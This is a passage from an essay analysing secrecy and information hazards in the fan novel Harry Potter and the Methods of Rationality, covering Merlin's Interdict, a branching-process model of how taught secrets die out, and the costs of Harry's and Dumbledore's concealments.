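But Slytherin's arrangement selects heirs by ancestry and by their ability to talk to snakes, and neither shows that a person can be trusted. Riddle met both conditions. The arrangement was also fragile, because any heir who wanted the secrets for himself could kill the teacher, and Quirrell tells Harry that Voldemort did so. Some readers found it odd that no earlier heir had done the same. If only Voldemort still knew Slytherin's lore, Harry presumably destroyed it when he wiped Voldemort's memory at the end of the novel.

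### How often a taught secret dies out

Slytherin needed a basilisk because a line of human teachers can easily break. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from Yudkowsky or the novel.

Suppose a witch teaches a secret to a few pupils, each of them teaches it to a few more, and so on. Let the number of pupils per teacher follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent random events) with mean *m*. Let *q* be the chance that the secret is eventually lost because the last people who know it die without teaching it to anyone.

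If the witch teaches nobody, the line ends with her. If she teaches one pupil, it ends with probability *q*, because the pupil is in the same position as she was. If she teaches two, both of their lines have to end, which happens with probability *q* × *q*. For *k* pupils the probability is *q* to the power *k*. Averaging over all the possible numbers of pupils gives:

*q* = exp(*m*(*q* − 1))

The value *q* = 1 always solves this equation. When *m* is greater than 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the chance of extinction.

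| Average pupils per teacher (*m*) | Chance that a given teacher has no pupils | Chance that the line eventually dies out (*q*) | Average number of holders in the tenth generation after the first witch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 1 |
| 1.5 | 22% | about 42% | about 58 |
| 2 | 14% | about 20% | about 1,000 |

When *m* = 1, each teacher replaces herself on average, but a secret can still die out. The number of holders can shrink again after a generation with extra pupils, while a generation with no pupils ends the line for good. Over eight centuries, or twenty generations of forty years, about 91 per cent of such secrets would disappear. The other 9 per cent would have about eleven living holders each, so the average across all the secrets would still be one.

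With two pupils per teacher, the secret usually survives, and almost all the risk of losing it comes in the first three generations, while few people know it. If it survives, about a thousand people know it by the tenth generation. Merlin presumably wanted dangerous magic to stay with a few careful people, but in this model the secret either dies out or becomes common. A guild could keep it within a small group by replacing each member who died, but its members would have to cooperate for centuries.

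The equation applies to helpful secrets as well as dangerous ones. If doctors who know a powerful cure teach 1.5 pupils on average, the cure has a 42 per cent chance of disappearing, the same as a weapon taught at the same rate. Uneven teaching raises the chance of extinction. Suppose most holders teach nobody or one pupil while a few run large schools, so that the number of pupils per holder follows a geometric distribution, which is more spread out than the Poisson. The chance of extinction is then 1 divided by *m*, or 67 per cent for an average of 1.5 pupils and 50 per cent for an average of two.

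Worse, a deadly spell could end up known only to the wizards Merlin would have trusted least, because reckless wizards may teach it to more pupils. Suppose careful wizards teach the spell to 0.8 pupils on average, reckless ones teach it to 1.5, and pupils take after their teachers. Every careful line of teaching then dies out eventually, while a reckless line has a 58 per cent chance of lasting forever. The model is crude, but it gives a reason to doubt that passing secrets from person to person keeps them in good hands.

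### Strengths and weaknesses of the ban

The Interdict has the advantage of needing no enforcer. Breit's censorship of fission papers depended on willing editors and a war, but Merlin's ban works in peacetime and on people who reject it.

The Interdict also doesn't depend on authors recognizing danger. A similar ban on catastrophic knowledge would have applied to McMillan and Abelson's paper on the route to plutonium, even though they missed its significance. Szilard and Fermi wouldn't have needed to agree on how cautious to be.

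The Interdict determines which secrets can't pass through books, but each holder still chooses whom to teach, so a murderer with a willing teacher can learn spells that a clever, decent person without one cannot. Hermione can master textbook magic by reading, but to learn the most powerful magic she would need a powerful wizard to take an interest in her, and many powerful wizards look down on children of non-magical parents. Draco's private practice at home shows the effect on a small scale. When he locks Harry in a classroom at the end of chapter 23, Harry's strongest unlocking spell fails, and Harry puts Draco's advantage down to practice rather than blood. Those are ordinary spells, and a well-connected pupil would have a far greater advantage in magic that no book can teach, so in this respect the ban protects powerful families as well as the public.

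The Interdict also can't prevent rediscovery. It stops wizards from sharing what they know in writing but not from making discoveries, and Harry makes one before the year is over. Wizards also know that some lost magic is possible because Hogwarts is still standing, which helps anyone trying to rediscover it. If a protective spell were itself powerful enough to fall under the ban, its inventor couldn't leave written instructions for people who might later face the danger it protects against.

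The same problem would have troubled the physicists of 1939. If something like the Interdict had covered the atomic bomb, Einstein could still have sent his letter to Roosevelt, since the ban doesn't hide the existence of a spell. But British officials might have found Frisch and Peierls's memorandum incomprehensible, and the two men would have had to explain it in person. German physicists could have worked out the same ideas and taught each other. The ban would have slowed both sides without ensuring that the less dangerous one got the bomb first.

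The reviewer su3su2u1 suggests that secrecy might be why wizards haven't already ended death and made thousands of Philosopher's Stones. This is plausible, but nobody in the story can check it. To judge whether the Interdict did more good than harm, a wizard would have to compare catastrophes that never happened with discoveries that nobody made. Merlin's decision might have saved the world several times, but later wizards would see only that their magic was weaker.

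Nobody outside fiction can impose such a ban. Anyone with the right training can understand published physics, whatever they intend to do with it, and no authority can make it unintelligible. People who want similar protection have to withhold the knowledge before it spreads, so somebody must decide what is dangerous and persuade or compel everyone else to go along. Even a treaty restricting AI research would need governments to agree on which research to restrict, and then to check on one another.

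## Harry's own secrets: partial Transfiguration and the Patronus

Harry himself has to make this kind of decision twice in his first year at Hogwarts. In his first term he discovers partial Transfiguration, a way of changing only part of an object. In January he works out the Patronus secret, the truth about Dementors. He keeps both from almost everyone, but for different reasons.

### Changing one patch of an eraser

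Wizards believe that Transfiguration works only on whole objects. A witch can turn a match into a needle, but not half a match into half a needle, and to change a small piece of a wall she would have to change the entire wall. When Draco locked Harry in a classroom, this limit kept Harry from turning a thin ring of the wall into sponge and pushing out the stone inside it.

At the start of HPMOR's *Chapter 28*, Harry and Hermione are trying to make things that might help people without magic. Hermione fails to produce a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and Harry concludes that they can't make what doesn't exist yet. He is already hiding from her that he tried to make a desktop nanofactory, the kind of machine the engineer Eric Drexler proposed for building things atom by atom. He also can't tell her about his one real discovery, how magic is inherited, because of his promise to Draco.

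Only the last experiment of the day works. Hermione turns a piece of thread into carbon nanotubes, which are far stronger than steel, and it holds a hundred kilograms. She points out that any other witch could have made it. Tired and discouraged, she says that children can't do things that grown-ups can't, and Harry takes this as a challenge.

He makes a list of every limit on magic he can remember and marks the ones that make least sense to a scientist. He moves the ones that a wizard ignorant of science would never question to the top, then looks for ways to attack them. He begins by trying to turn air into a paperclip. This fails, and he decides that wizards may be right about air, since its molecules never stay still. Next he tries to turn one spot on a rubber eraser into steel, and it takes him five attempts:

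1. He tells himself that the eraser is a collection of atoms, and that the atoms in the spot are just as good a collection as the whole. Nothing happens.
2. He reminds himself that the solid eraser he sees is a picture in his brain, and that the real one is somewhere outside it. Nothing happens.
3. He reflects that people think about the world on many levels, from countries down to quarks, while nature has only the lowest level and no separate law for erasers. Nothing happens.
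4. He gives up atoms for quantum mechanics, in which the eraser is roughly one factor in a vast mathematical function, as 3 is a factor of 6. The spot is then a slightly smaller factor. Nothing happens.
5. He stops thinking of the wand as changing anything over time, and thinks of it as fixing a relation between a past state and a future one. The spot turns to metal.

The last idea comes from timeless physics, a speculative view that most physicists don't hold, in which time is not a basic feature of the world. Harry is sure that no other wizard could have done partial Transfiguration. He says someone with non-magical parents might have read about timeless physics, but would have treated it as an odd belief about distant things. The hard part is sincerely believing the idea, so a thief who stole a written description of the technique would have gained little.

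### Dumbledore's request

Hermione undoes the change and makes Harry agree to ask a professor before he tries anything else. He tells McGonagall that he may be able to do something in Transfiguration that everyone thinks is impossible. She orders him to say no more until she has consulted Dumbledore and they have all moved somewhere secure. Dumbledore had told her to do this if Harry ever made such a claim. If Harry had begun by describing his idea, she would have ignored it as illogical, because in her view changing half of a metal ball is changing the ball.

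In his private workroom, Dumbledore asks how the results could differ from ordinary Transfiguration. McGonagall suggests that something strange might happen where the two substances meet, but drops the idea because wizards can already turn an object into one with two different parts. Neither of them can think of a reason the technique would be dangerous, so Dumbledore chooses "the second degree of caution". McGonagall accepts his judgement because he has tried thousands of new Transfigurations without ever choosing too low a degree.

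Even the second degree requires a lot of equipment. The two professors put up wards, including one that detects Transfigured material in the air, and strap Harry into a safety chair. A shell of force with its own air supply surrounds him, with only his wand sticking out. If anything starts to burn, they can throw it out through one skylight, and Harry can leave through another. McGonagall tells him these are ordinary precautions for any Transfiguration that nobody has tried before.

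A few minutes later, Harry has turned a patch of a metal ball into glass. Transfiguring the whole ball would have taken him more than half an hour. After another half hour of tests, McGonagall is satisfied that partial Transfiguration is as safe as the ordinary kind.

Dumbledore congratulates Harry and advises him to keep the discovery secret, "at least for now". When Harry admits that he has told Hermione, Dumbledore instructs him to swear her to secrecy. Harry may tell others only if he has an extremely good reason and they swear too. He may practise turning glass to steel and steel to glass, with Hermione watching for signs of illness.

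When Harry asks why, Dumbledore answers, "Because you can do something that no one else will believe you can do," and says this surprise may prove to be Harry's critical advantage. He and McGonagall had just looked for a danger in the technique and found none, and he doesn't claim that it could harm the public.

Dumbledore gives McGonagall the rest of his reasoning only after Harry has left. Years earlier she heard the seer Sybill Trelawney foretell that the person able to defeat the Dark Lord would have a power the Dark Lord knows not. Dumbledore wants to protect anything that might be this power. He admits that partial Transfiguration may not be it, and that he had hoped for something that would help him find Voldemort's horcrux. But he thinks even the smallest thing may decide the outcome if it stays unexpected. Harry has promised silence without hearing about the prophecy, and McGonagall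 urged him to agree before she understood the request.

Dumbledore's request is reasonable given what he knows. Nobody's life depends on learning partial Transfiguration that year, and he expects that another wizard would need months to learn it, if they could learn it at all. The safety test is weaker because it checks only whether the technique might hurt Harry by accident, and nobody in the room asks what a murderer could do with it.

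### Thirty-six Death Eaters and a thread

Harry uses partial Transfiguration in chapter 114, in the graveyard scene, which Yudkowsky set as an exam for his readers. The rules allowed Harry only abilities he had already shown, so the solution had been available to readers since chapter 28. Harry may not raise his wand and may speak only in Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which nobody can lie. Transfiguration needs no words, but his wand touches only air, which can't be Transfigured, so an ordinary wizard in his position could do nothing.

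Harry can change a speck of the wand itself. From its tip he draws out a thread of spider silk, using a cubic millimetre of material for every ten centimetres. While he keeps Voldemort talking, he extends the thread around the neck of each Death Eater and joins the loops to a circle in the middle. Then he turns the silk into carbon nanotubes and runs two more threads to Voldemort's wrists. He shrinks the threads that cross the circle to a quarter of their length, which pulls every loop tight, beheading the Death Eaters and cutting off Voldemort's hands.

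Two parts of this method were never secret. Harry knew that a nanotube thread could bear a great weight, and he had tested whether a Transfigured rod could lift a load as it shrank. Any competent wizard with a chemistry book could have discovered both. Only the ability to Transfigure part of an object was secret, and Yudkowsky states in the scene that Voldemort didn't know about it.

Voldemort could have defended himself by taking Harry's wand away if he had known that partial Transfiguration existed, even without learning how to do it. The Interdict of Merlin doesn't conceal that a spell exists, so Dumbledore had to hide the technique's existence. Harry even tells Voldemort, truthfully, that he has abilities Voldemort doesn't know about and could cause a huge explosion without speaking. Voldemort thinks this must be a bluff, and the warning is too vague for him to act on.

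Dumbledore's rule also protected Harry from a danger neither of them saw. If Dumbledore had asked him to tell only people he trusted, Harry might well have told Quirrell, his favourite teacher, who was secretly Voldemort. A rule of silence with a few sworn exceptions can work even when nobody knows who the enemy is.

Dumbledore and McGonagall missed the danger of the explosion Harry threatens. He could turn a cubic millimetre of his wand into antimatter, which destroys ordinary matter on contact and releases the energy of both. Yudkowsky gives no figure for the blast, but a cubic millimetre of wood weighs a little under a milligram, and that much antimatter would release about as much energy as thirty tonnes of TNT. Harry is right that this would not end the world, but a cubic centimetre would release a thousand times as much energy, roughly twice that of the Hiroshima bomb.

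The danger comes more from knowledge of physics than from partial Transfiguration. A wizard who understood antimatter could presumably make it from a whole grain of sand by the ordinary method that Hogwarts teaches to eleven-year-olds. Partial Transfiguration makes the raw material easier to find, since any solid object will do. Wizards don't know enough physics to blow up cities, and nobody at Hogwarts is trying to keep them from learning it.

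### Why Harry goes on hiding it

Voldemort's defeat removes the reason Dumbledore gave Harry for keeping partial Transfiguration secret, yet Harry immediately hides it more thoroughly. He roughens the stumps of Voldemort's wrists so that nobody will connect their clean cuts with the Death Eaters' necks, then arranges the scene to look as if Hermione destroyed Voldemort. In chapter 119, Amelia Bones, the head of magical law enforcement, tells him that her investigators can't explain why so many heads fell off, and he suggests that she need not look into it too hard. When she mentions that one of the dead men may have left a ghost, he asks her to get rid of it before anyone can talk to it.

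Harry justifies the secrecy by saying it would be better if nobody knew he had been there. He has just killed the fathers of several schoolmates, including Draco's. Secrecy now protects him, and perhaps his plans for the country, rather than helping him surprise an enemy. The danger antimatter poses to the public would be a better reason, but Harry doesn't give it to Bones.

Harry does reason about danger on that scale in the graveyard, where he says that the Unbreakable Vow, his oath never to risk destroying the world, limits what he may reveal. He suspects he could devise a way to destroy the world, and telling Voldemort his ideas might either cause the destruction or help prevent it. He says he isn't allowed to decide this alone and would have to wake Hermione and consult her. He is stalling for time, but he says it in Parseltongue, so he must believe it. Later he offers to tell Voldemort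 every secret that doesn't put the world at risk, without saying whether that includes partial Transfiguration.

In chapter 119 Harry also receives the Line of Merlin, a short stone rod that Merlin's successors hand down. It opens the sealed places where they store things too dangerous for general use. Harry reflects that the rod can reject an obviously unworthy holder but will someday pass to someone with a flaw too subtle for it to detect. If he seals something away where later holders can reach it, he should assume that one of them will misuse it. If one holder in a hundred were secretly unfit, the chance that seventy holders in a row were all fit would be only about one half. Harry therefore compares the eventual disaster with the good the thing could do over thousands of years. He applies this reasoning to Merlin's vaults, and his next thought is "Merlin, you idiot". The reasoning is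 a far more serious case for secrecy than anything Dumbledore said about partial Transfiguration.

### What Harry learns about Dementors

The Patronus Charm produces a silver light, or a silver animal if cast well. In *Chapter 43*, pupils learn to cast it by making a series of exact wand movements while filling their minds with a warm, happy memory. The charm takes little magical strength, so first-years can try it. Harry and Hermione fail with every memory they try, although their teacher finds nothing wrong with Harry's wandwork. Both feel that the final gesture is somehow wrong for them.

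People who can't cast the Patronus Charm may be unhappy, though most pupils assume they are wicked. Harry reads in a library book that Godric Gryffindor, one of the school's founders, spent most of his life fighting just wars and burying the young wizards who followed him, and never managed to cast the charm. Harry concludes that Gryffindor was a good man but an unhappy one.

When a Dementor comes to Hogwarts for the pupils to practise on, Harry asks them what they saw under its cloak. Seamus Finnigan saw something dead that had lain in water, Anthony Goldstein a very tall dead man, and Neville Longbottom something half dissolved. Dumbledore sees a thin, naked man who isn't decaying, and explains that a Dementor looks less terrible the less a person fears it. Harry sees nothing, because he has trained himself to notice when he is imagining something and rejects the images he imagines.

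When Harry tries the Patronus Charm himself, the Dementor feeds on him until he can feel only cruelty, and Hermione brings him back with a kiss. He then returns, casts a different version of the charm and destroys the Dementor. According to the HPMOR Wiki, he has worked out that Dementors are a physical form of death and of people's fear of it. The ordinary charm shields its casters from this fear without their realizing it.

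Some readers doubted the identification, asking why chocolate should cure the effects of death and why a Dementor's worst attack leaves its victim in a coma instead of killing him. The best evidence for Harry's theory within the story is that he used it to destroy the Dementor, something Quirrell says even Merlin never managed.

### Why Harry can't explain

When Dumbledore asks what happy thought Harry used, Harry answers in *Chapter 46* that he thought of his absolute rejection of death as the natural order. Dumbledore and Quirrell ask him to explain. Harry starts to, but stops because he realizes what the explanation would do to them.

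The ordinary Patronus Charm works only while the caster doesn't know that the happy memory is there to keep out the fear of death. Someone who learns this can't forget it, and trying not to think of death brings it to mind, so they could never cast an animal Patronus again. They could cast Harry's version instead only if they rejected death as he does, and Harry thinks most wizards haven't had the upbringing for that. Revealing the secret would therefore let a few people destroy Dementors but leave most without their only defence against them.

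They would also lose the ability to send messages by Patronus that nobody can forge or intercept, which Quirrell considers of enormous military importance. Dumbledore uses one to tell McGonagall where to bring Harry for the Transfiguration test. If he learned the secret and couldn't cast Harry's version of the charm, he would lose his safest means of communication in a war.

Harry has by then already given away part of the secret. Dumbledore and Quirrell know that the new charm depends on rejecting death, and both are clever enough that they might work out the truth about Dementors from that. Quirrell scolds Dumbledore for pressing Harry about a spell Dumbledore can't cast, then advises Harry never to give the reason for a refusal, and to prepare any hints at leisure rather than in the middle of a conversation. The advice is sound, but Harry ignores it in the graveyard and tells Voldemort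 that he has set the Dementors to hunt him. Voldemort concludes at once that Dementors respond to what people expect of them, and that this has many uses.

As they walk back to the castle, Quirrell then asks whether Dumbledore was the only person Harry was unwilling to tell. Harry's argument doesn't apply to Quirrell, who can't cast the ordinary charm and so has no shield to lose. Harry refuses anyway, because he wants time to think. This turns out to be the right choice, because Quirrell is Voldemort, though Harry doesn't know it.

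Hermione can't cast the charm yet either, but Dumbledore has told her that she will succeed when she is older, so learning the secret could deprive her of a protection she would otherwise gain. She is also terrified of Dementors. Harry tells her that he has found out why they both failed, and that unhappiness had nothing to do with it. He gives her a sealed paper that she may open if she ever has to fight a Dementor, with the secret written so cryptically that a stranger who found it wouldn't know it concerned Dementors. Hermione badly wants to read it but puts it away unopened. She knows what sort of thing the paper contains, so her choice is the closest anyone in these scenes comes to consenting to ignorance.

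Harry also suspects that he isn't the first to keep this secret. He reflects that Gryffindor told nobody, and neither did Rowena Ravenclaw, another founder, if she knew. Any number of other wizards might have worked it out and said nothing. Their silence would explain why the books describe Gryffindor's failure without properly accounting for it. But the evidence is thin, since Gryffindor had buried many friends and might have failed simply because he was unhappy. The books would also look the same whether every discoverer had kept the secret or nobody had ever discovered it.

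### Two secrets compared

A reader in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 20*, on LessWrong, noticed that Harry made both discoveries by ignoring what wizards believe and concentrating on his own beliefs. But the discoveries have opposite effects on people who hear about them. A witch who learned that Harry can change part of an eraser could still Transfigure a whole one.

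| | Partial Transfiguration | The Patronus secret |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for silence | Voldemort could prepare for it | Learning it disables the ordinary charm |
| Who decides | Dumbledore asks and Harry agrees | Harry alone |
| What has to stay hidden | That it is possible | Why the ordinary charm works |
| Who may know | People who swear silence, for an extremely good reason | People who must fight Dementors and have no better defence |
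| What ends the need | Voldemort finding out, or his defeat | The end of the Dementors |

An oath of secrecy is enough to make partial Transfiguration safe to share, since Hermione can know about it without doing any harm as long as she keeps quiet. It is not enough for the Patronus secret, because Dumbledore would have lost the ability to cast the charm on hearing it, whatever he had sworn. Harry could therefore use the Patronus secret as a weapon, by explaining it to an enemy who relied on a Patronus.

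McGonagall could also check Dumbledore's decision, because she saw the technique, helped to test it and could have objected to the secrecy. Nobody could check Harry's decision in this way. When Harry announces that Dumbledore mustn't know something, Dumbledore asks whether this is the truth or whether Harry is "just pretending to be wise". Harry can't answer this fair question without doing the damage he is trying to prevent. Only someone who had already lost the charm, or never had it, could have safely heard his reasoning and told him whether it was sound, and the obvious candidate that evening was Quirrell.

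Harry tells Hermione that the Patronus secret must be kept "for now", much as Dumbledore had said of partial Transfiguration. In chapter 119 he can see how the need for secrecy might end. Hermione has come back from the dead, so he expects her to believe that death can be defeated, whether or not she could before. He predicts that she will soon go to Azkaban and destroy every Dementor there. If no Dementors were left anywhere, wizards would no longer need the ordinary charm for protection, and those who learned the secret could lose only their silver messengers.

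## What secrecy costs the characters

Harry's silence about partial Transfiguration saves his life, and his silence about Dementors lets his friends keep their protection against them. Most of the other secrets turn out worse. Characters repeatedly hide things from people who could have helped them, and Quirrell benefits most.

### The nanotube thread

In chapter 28 of HPMOR, the morning when Harry discovers partial Transfiguration nearly ends badly. Before making any carbon nanotubes, Hermione asks whether they are safe, and Harry answers that they are only rolled-up graphite, the material in pencils. She feels she has missed something but is too tired to work out what.

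At lunch Hermione recites the rules of Transfiguration to herself and remembers the Alzheimer's pill she had tried to make. Pupils promise never to Transfigure anything that looks like food or goes inside a human body. Her first thought is to make sure that neither she nor Harry mentions the pill in front of McGonagall, who might ban them from the subject. Then she realizes that the thread is worse, because if it unravelled, someone could breathe in its tiny fibres before they changed back. She runs to the classroom, orders Harry out and cancels the spell, and a hundred kilograms of metal crash to the floor behind the door.

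Nobody is hurt, but Hermione says they could have spoiled McGonagall's perfect safety record, and Harry replies, "let's not tell her about this, shall we?" When McGonagall and Dumbledore later test partial Transfiguration, they believe nobody has ever tried it. Nothing in the scene suggests Harry tells them he has already done it at a classroom table with no protection. McGonagall is appalled just to learn that he discussed the idea with another pupil first.

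The harm from secrecy is small, but it falls on other people. Harry guesses that teachers never forbid unsupervised experiments because the danger is too obvious to mention. He and Hermione have just shown that the danger isn't obvious, but McGonagall never hears about it, so she can't warn next year's class or have the two of them examined. Hermione has to ask Harry whether he feels healthy and take his word for it.

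### The promise to Draco

Harry's promise to Draco also keeps him from telling Hermione that morning what he has found about how magic is inherited, which would have answered her doubt that children can discover anything new. She leaves for lunch, and Harry, in a cold temper, starts experimenting alone while the thread still hangs a few paces away. Hermione is exhausted and might have left anyway, but she decides without knowing the best evidence against her view.

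The promise protects Draco, who has told the other Slytherins that he is only pretending to be Harry's friend. But it also stops Harry from showing the finding to Hermione, who has a strong interest in it. She is Muggle-born, and people like Draco's father claim that witches like her are weakening magic. The finding is evidence that they are wrong.

Secrecy also keeps others from criticizing Harry's theory. Yudkowsky told Gretta that he privately imagines Harry has the genetics backwards. In his version, people are magical by default, and Muggles carry an artificial chromosome that cancels their magic. This would explain why wizards with recent Muggle-born ancestors have more Squib children, which Yudkowsky says Draco would have pointed out and Harry would at first have dismissed. The Bayesian Conspiracy had only two members, so there was nobody else to settle such a disagreement.

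Hermione is good at challenging Harry's ideas. In chapter 22, Harry expects to show that the exact words of a spell don't matter, and she asks whether he really thinks that, at eleven, he is smarter than all the wizards who disagree. "Of course," he says. The first test proves him wrong within about an hour, and he has to scrap the experiments he had planned to run until December. She can tease him about it because she refused to take part until he explained what they were testing.

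During the spell test, Harry doesn't tell Hermione which spells he has altered, because her expectations might affect the result. She knows that he is withholding something and why, and he tells her what he changed once she has cast the spell, so the secret does her almost no harm.

### Quirrell and the prison

Harry's silence about Quirrell does far more damage. Quirrell starts winning Harry's trust early. *Chapter 20* opens with Harry lying on a comfortable bed, having eaten his fill of expensive chocolates, after the lesson in which older pupils beat him. Yudkowsky told Gretta that a clever villain who wanted to put someone through an ordeal without being resented would obviously provide a quiet room and some chocolate.

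Months later, Quirrell gets Harry to promise secrecy before explaining his plan. He then says that Voldemort tortured and twisted Bellatrix Black into becoming his most feared servant, so an innocent woman is dying in Azkaban. Harry cannot check this story. Dumbledore and others who fought in the war could at least have questioned it, but because of his promise, Harry can consult only Quirrell.

A guard in the prison confronts Harry and Quirrell, and Quirrell casts the Killing Curse at him. Harry blocks it with his Patronus. Quirrell says afterwards that he expected the guard to dodge, and Harry keeps the secret. By then he has his own reason to keep it, because revealing it would mean confessing to a crime. He gains an alibi by using his Time-Turner, a device that takes him a few hours back in time, to return to the restaurant where he and Quirrell had been having lunch.

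In chapter 61, Dumbledore and his allies consider whether Voldemort wants Bellatrix for a ritual that requires a servant's flesh and would give him a new body. They are right to suspect him but don't know that he teaches at their school. Harry could tell them who took Bellatrix but doesn't.

Quirrell therefore keeps his post, and goes on to frame Hermione for the attempted murder of Draco and to arrange her death. *Methods of Rationality predictions*, a collection of readers' forecasts, lists revealing the truth about Bellatrix's escape as one way Harry might save Hermione at her trial. He saves her another way and keeps the secret.

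### Why nobody corrected Harry

A promise to Quirrell would have mattered less if Harry had been in the habit of confiding in other adults. Gretta asked Yudkowsky how he had dealt with a common flaw in books about young wizards, that their troubles would often end if they asked a grown-up for help. He answered that he gave the children reasons to distrust each adult. After seeing Dumbledore set fire to a chicken, Harry doesn't go to him for sane advice. McGonagall, the more natural choice, tells Harry that she doesn't want to hear anything wrong about the Defence Professor, because the position is cursed and the school has adapted to that.

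The school has one safeguard, a rule that evidently forbids pupils to follow a Defence Professor's orders in Transfiguration. In chapter 28 Hermione checks whether she and Harry have broken it. But the rule protects pupils only in Transfiguration, and McGonagall has left Harry with nobody to tell about anything else.

Hermione keeps quiet as well. In *Chapter 78*, on 4 April 1992, she has missed a planning meeting for a mock battle and keeps looking around as though someone might attack her. She asks her friend Susan Bones whether Draco might be plotting something. When Susan asks whether she has found a clue, Hermione, almost in tears, says she was just thinking about it. Susan's aunt, the head of magical law enforcement, is at Hogwarts that day to watch the battle, and so is Dumbledore. Quirrell has been working to turn Hermione against Draco, and soon afterwards the authorities arrest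 her for trying to kill him, a crime she remembers only because Quirrell altered her memory.

Still, telling Susan might not have saved Hermione. A moment earlier, Susan had reassured her that Professor Quirrell was in charge and wouldn't let anything bad happen. Anyone Hermione told would probably have gone to him for help.

Some readers made the same mistake. In the *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 16*, one said they had been reluctant to believe Quirrell was Voldemort because Harry was much smarter than they were "and he trusted Quirrell". Another thought this was a surprisingly good reason in real life. A third was reminded of charlatans who had fooled scientists but not magicians. The readers had seen scenes that Harry hadn't, and most knew that Quirrell serves Voldemort in Rowling's first book. Those who deferred to Harry set aside this better evidence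 and relied on a clever boy whose judgement nobody was checking.

People who keep clues secret from one another can miss a danger they would recognise if they shared them. To use invented numbers, suppose a given Defence Professor has a 1 in 50 chance of being Voldemort. Three people each hold one independent clue, and each clue is five times as likely if he is Voldemort as if he isn't. A person with one clue should put the chance at about 9 per cent and might reasonably do nothing. If the three share their clues, the odds rise from 1:49 to 125:49, or about 72 per cent.

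### Dumbledore's prophecies

Dumbledore held one of the missing clues. In the letters Harry opens in HPMOR's *Chapter 119*, Dumbledore explains that he listened to every recorded prophecy when Voldemort was winning the first war. One said that Harry might have to raise his hand against a mentor he loved. Dumbledore assumed he was this mentor and expected to become a dark figure Harry would have to overcome. He was wrong, as Yudkowsky confirmed to Gretta, and some of the prophecies he applied to himself were about Quirrell.

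Dumbledore read the prophecy without knowing what had happened in Azkaban. Harry knew, but he hadn't read the prophecy. McGonagall, who could see how fond Harry was of Quirrell, might have made the connection if Dumbledore had shown her the wording. Dumbledore missed what would have been obvious to others because he thought the prophecy was about him.

Dumbledore's secrecy also meant that nobody could object to his plan, because nobody else knew it. Many prophecies foretold that the world was doomed, and some named Harry as its destroyer. The ones about Harry foretold the end of the world but not the end of life, so Dumbledore set out to bring about the conditions they described. He made sure that Voldemort learned of one of these prophecies, though he feared this would lead to the deaths of Harry's parents, and it did. He also smashed a rock on six-year-old Harry's windowsill without ever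 learning why he had to.

Even Dumbledore's chosen successors are unprepared. Amelia Bones believes he left her the Line of Merlin, the rod that confers leadership of the wizards' governing council. It doesn't respond to her, and with the country in turmoil she has to ask McGonagall what Dumbledore has done. McGonagall has two letters for Harry but doesn't know what they say.

Dumbledore could have asked his ally Alastor Moody about the plan without telling him every prophecy, and he writes that failing to heed Moody more and sooner is among his greatest regrets. He had a defence for his secrecy, since according to the prophecies Harry must not look at them, and what Voldemort did after learning of one shows how dangerous they could be. The gamble also seems to have worked, since Harry is alive and Voldemort is beaten, but one good result can't show that the plan was wise.

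### Secret techniques and secret conduct

Much of the harm in these cases comes from hiding what somebody did, rather than from hiding how to do something dangerous. McGonagall already knew how to Transfigure a thread, but she needed to know that two pupils had been careless with one. Harry could have reported that Quirrell had tried to kill a guard without explaining how Dementors work.

In chapter 119, Moody asks Harry whether he is certain he destroyed Voldemort's horcrux. Harry weighs "the possible disasters of silence" and admits that there were many horcruxes, so he instead erased most of Voldemort's memory and turned him into the emerald on Harry's ring. Moody proposes putting alarms and enchantments on the ring in case Harry forgets to maintain the Transfiguration. By admitting this, Harry gains a safeguard against Voldemort's return, and he still hasn't told anyone how he killed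 the Death Eaters.

Other cases fit less well. Harry's finding about inheritance is neither a dangerous technique nor misconduct, and he hides it to protect a friend. Some conduct should also stay secret. McGonagall knows that Snape, the Potions teacher who seems hostile, can be trusted because he still loves Harry's dead mother, and she has good reason not to tell an eleven-year-old this. Snape's secret is safer than Quirrell's because Dumbledore and McGonagall both know it and can watch him.

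A secret technique can also hide what its user has done. Bones's investigators can't work out how the Death Eaters died because they don't know that partial Transfiguration exists. Bartemius Crouch, a senior official, misses the meeting because he is grieving for his son, who was one of the dead. Harry hears this, hides his reaction and says nothing. He may have sound reasons for concealing the technique, but the secrecy also spares him from answering to Crouch.

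A short fan fiction based on the novel presents the dispute as a conversation between Harry and Luna Lovegood, who is still too young for Hogwarts in Yudkowsky's story. Luna asks about a government conspiracy, but Harry thinks she means his own, casts 27 security spells and reveals that it exists. She accuses the conspirators of running the country without being elected and wiping their enemies' memories. Harry replies that open discussion works until somebody has dangerous knowledge, such as powerful spells, and refuses to name one. Luna objects that everyone who wants to suppress free speech claims this. "Sometimes it's true," says Harry. He admits that he hasn't tested the spells, and she tells him that a secret hypothesis he is afraid to test is the least falsifiable thinking she has ever heard of.

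Luna complains about what powerful people do, while Harry defends hiding what they know. His reply would be a fair answer to someone asking for a dangerous spell, but it doesn't excuse the memory-wiping. Luna goes too far when she treats an untested danger as an empty claim, since nobody should have to set off a bomb to prove that it works. But Harry could let a few competent people examine his reasoning in confidence, as he did when Dumbledore and McGonagall tested partial Transfiguration.

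### Whether the novel favours secrecy

Yudkowsky's background for the story supports restricting dangerous techniques. He told Gretta that Merlin imposed the Interdict because wizards were discovering and spreading so much destructive magic that civilization was becoming unstable. He imagines a longer cycle in which, again and again, magic nearly destroys everything and somebody casts a spell to limit it. The laws of physics may be one of these limits, none of which works perfectly. He calls this a rationalization of a world that Rowling made up, so it shows how he likes to think about the setting rather than what he would recommend in the real world.

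Yudkowsky is less favourable to secrecy about people. He said that when he put obstacles between Harry and the adults, he was asking himself how to "prevent these people from being sensible". He evidently thinks that telling a responsible adult was sensible and would have wrecked Quirrell's plots. But the novel is only weak evidence that openness works, because he decided what happened. He made silence about Quirrell disastrous, and also wrote the graveyard scene so that a secret technique would save Harry.

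The ending leaves the question open too, because Harry has learned only part of the lesson. He confides in Moody, but when Bones asks what Dumbledore's second letter says, he tells her it is a confession that Dumbledore killed Harry's pet rock. This is true, but it hides from the head of law enforcement that prophecies name Harry as the destroyer of the world. He has also given Hermione the credit for defeating Voldemort without asking her, and he wonders whether he should have. After she comes back to life, somebody tells her that Harry was at a Quidditch game, and she asks where he really was.

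## The theory of information hazards and the question of influence

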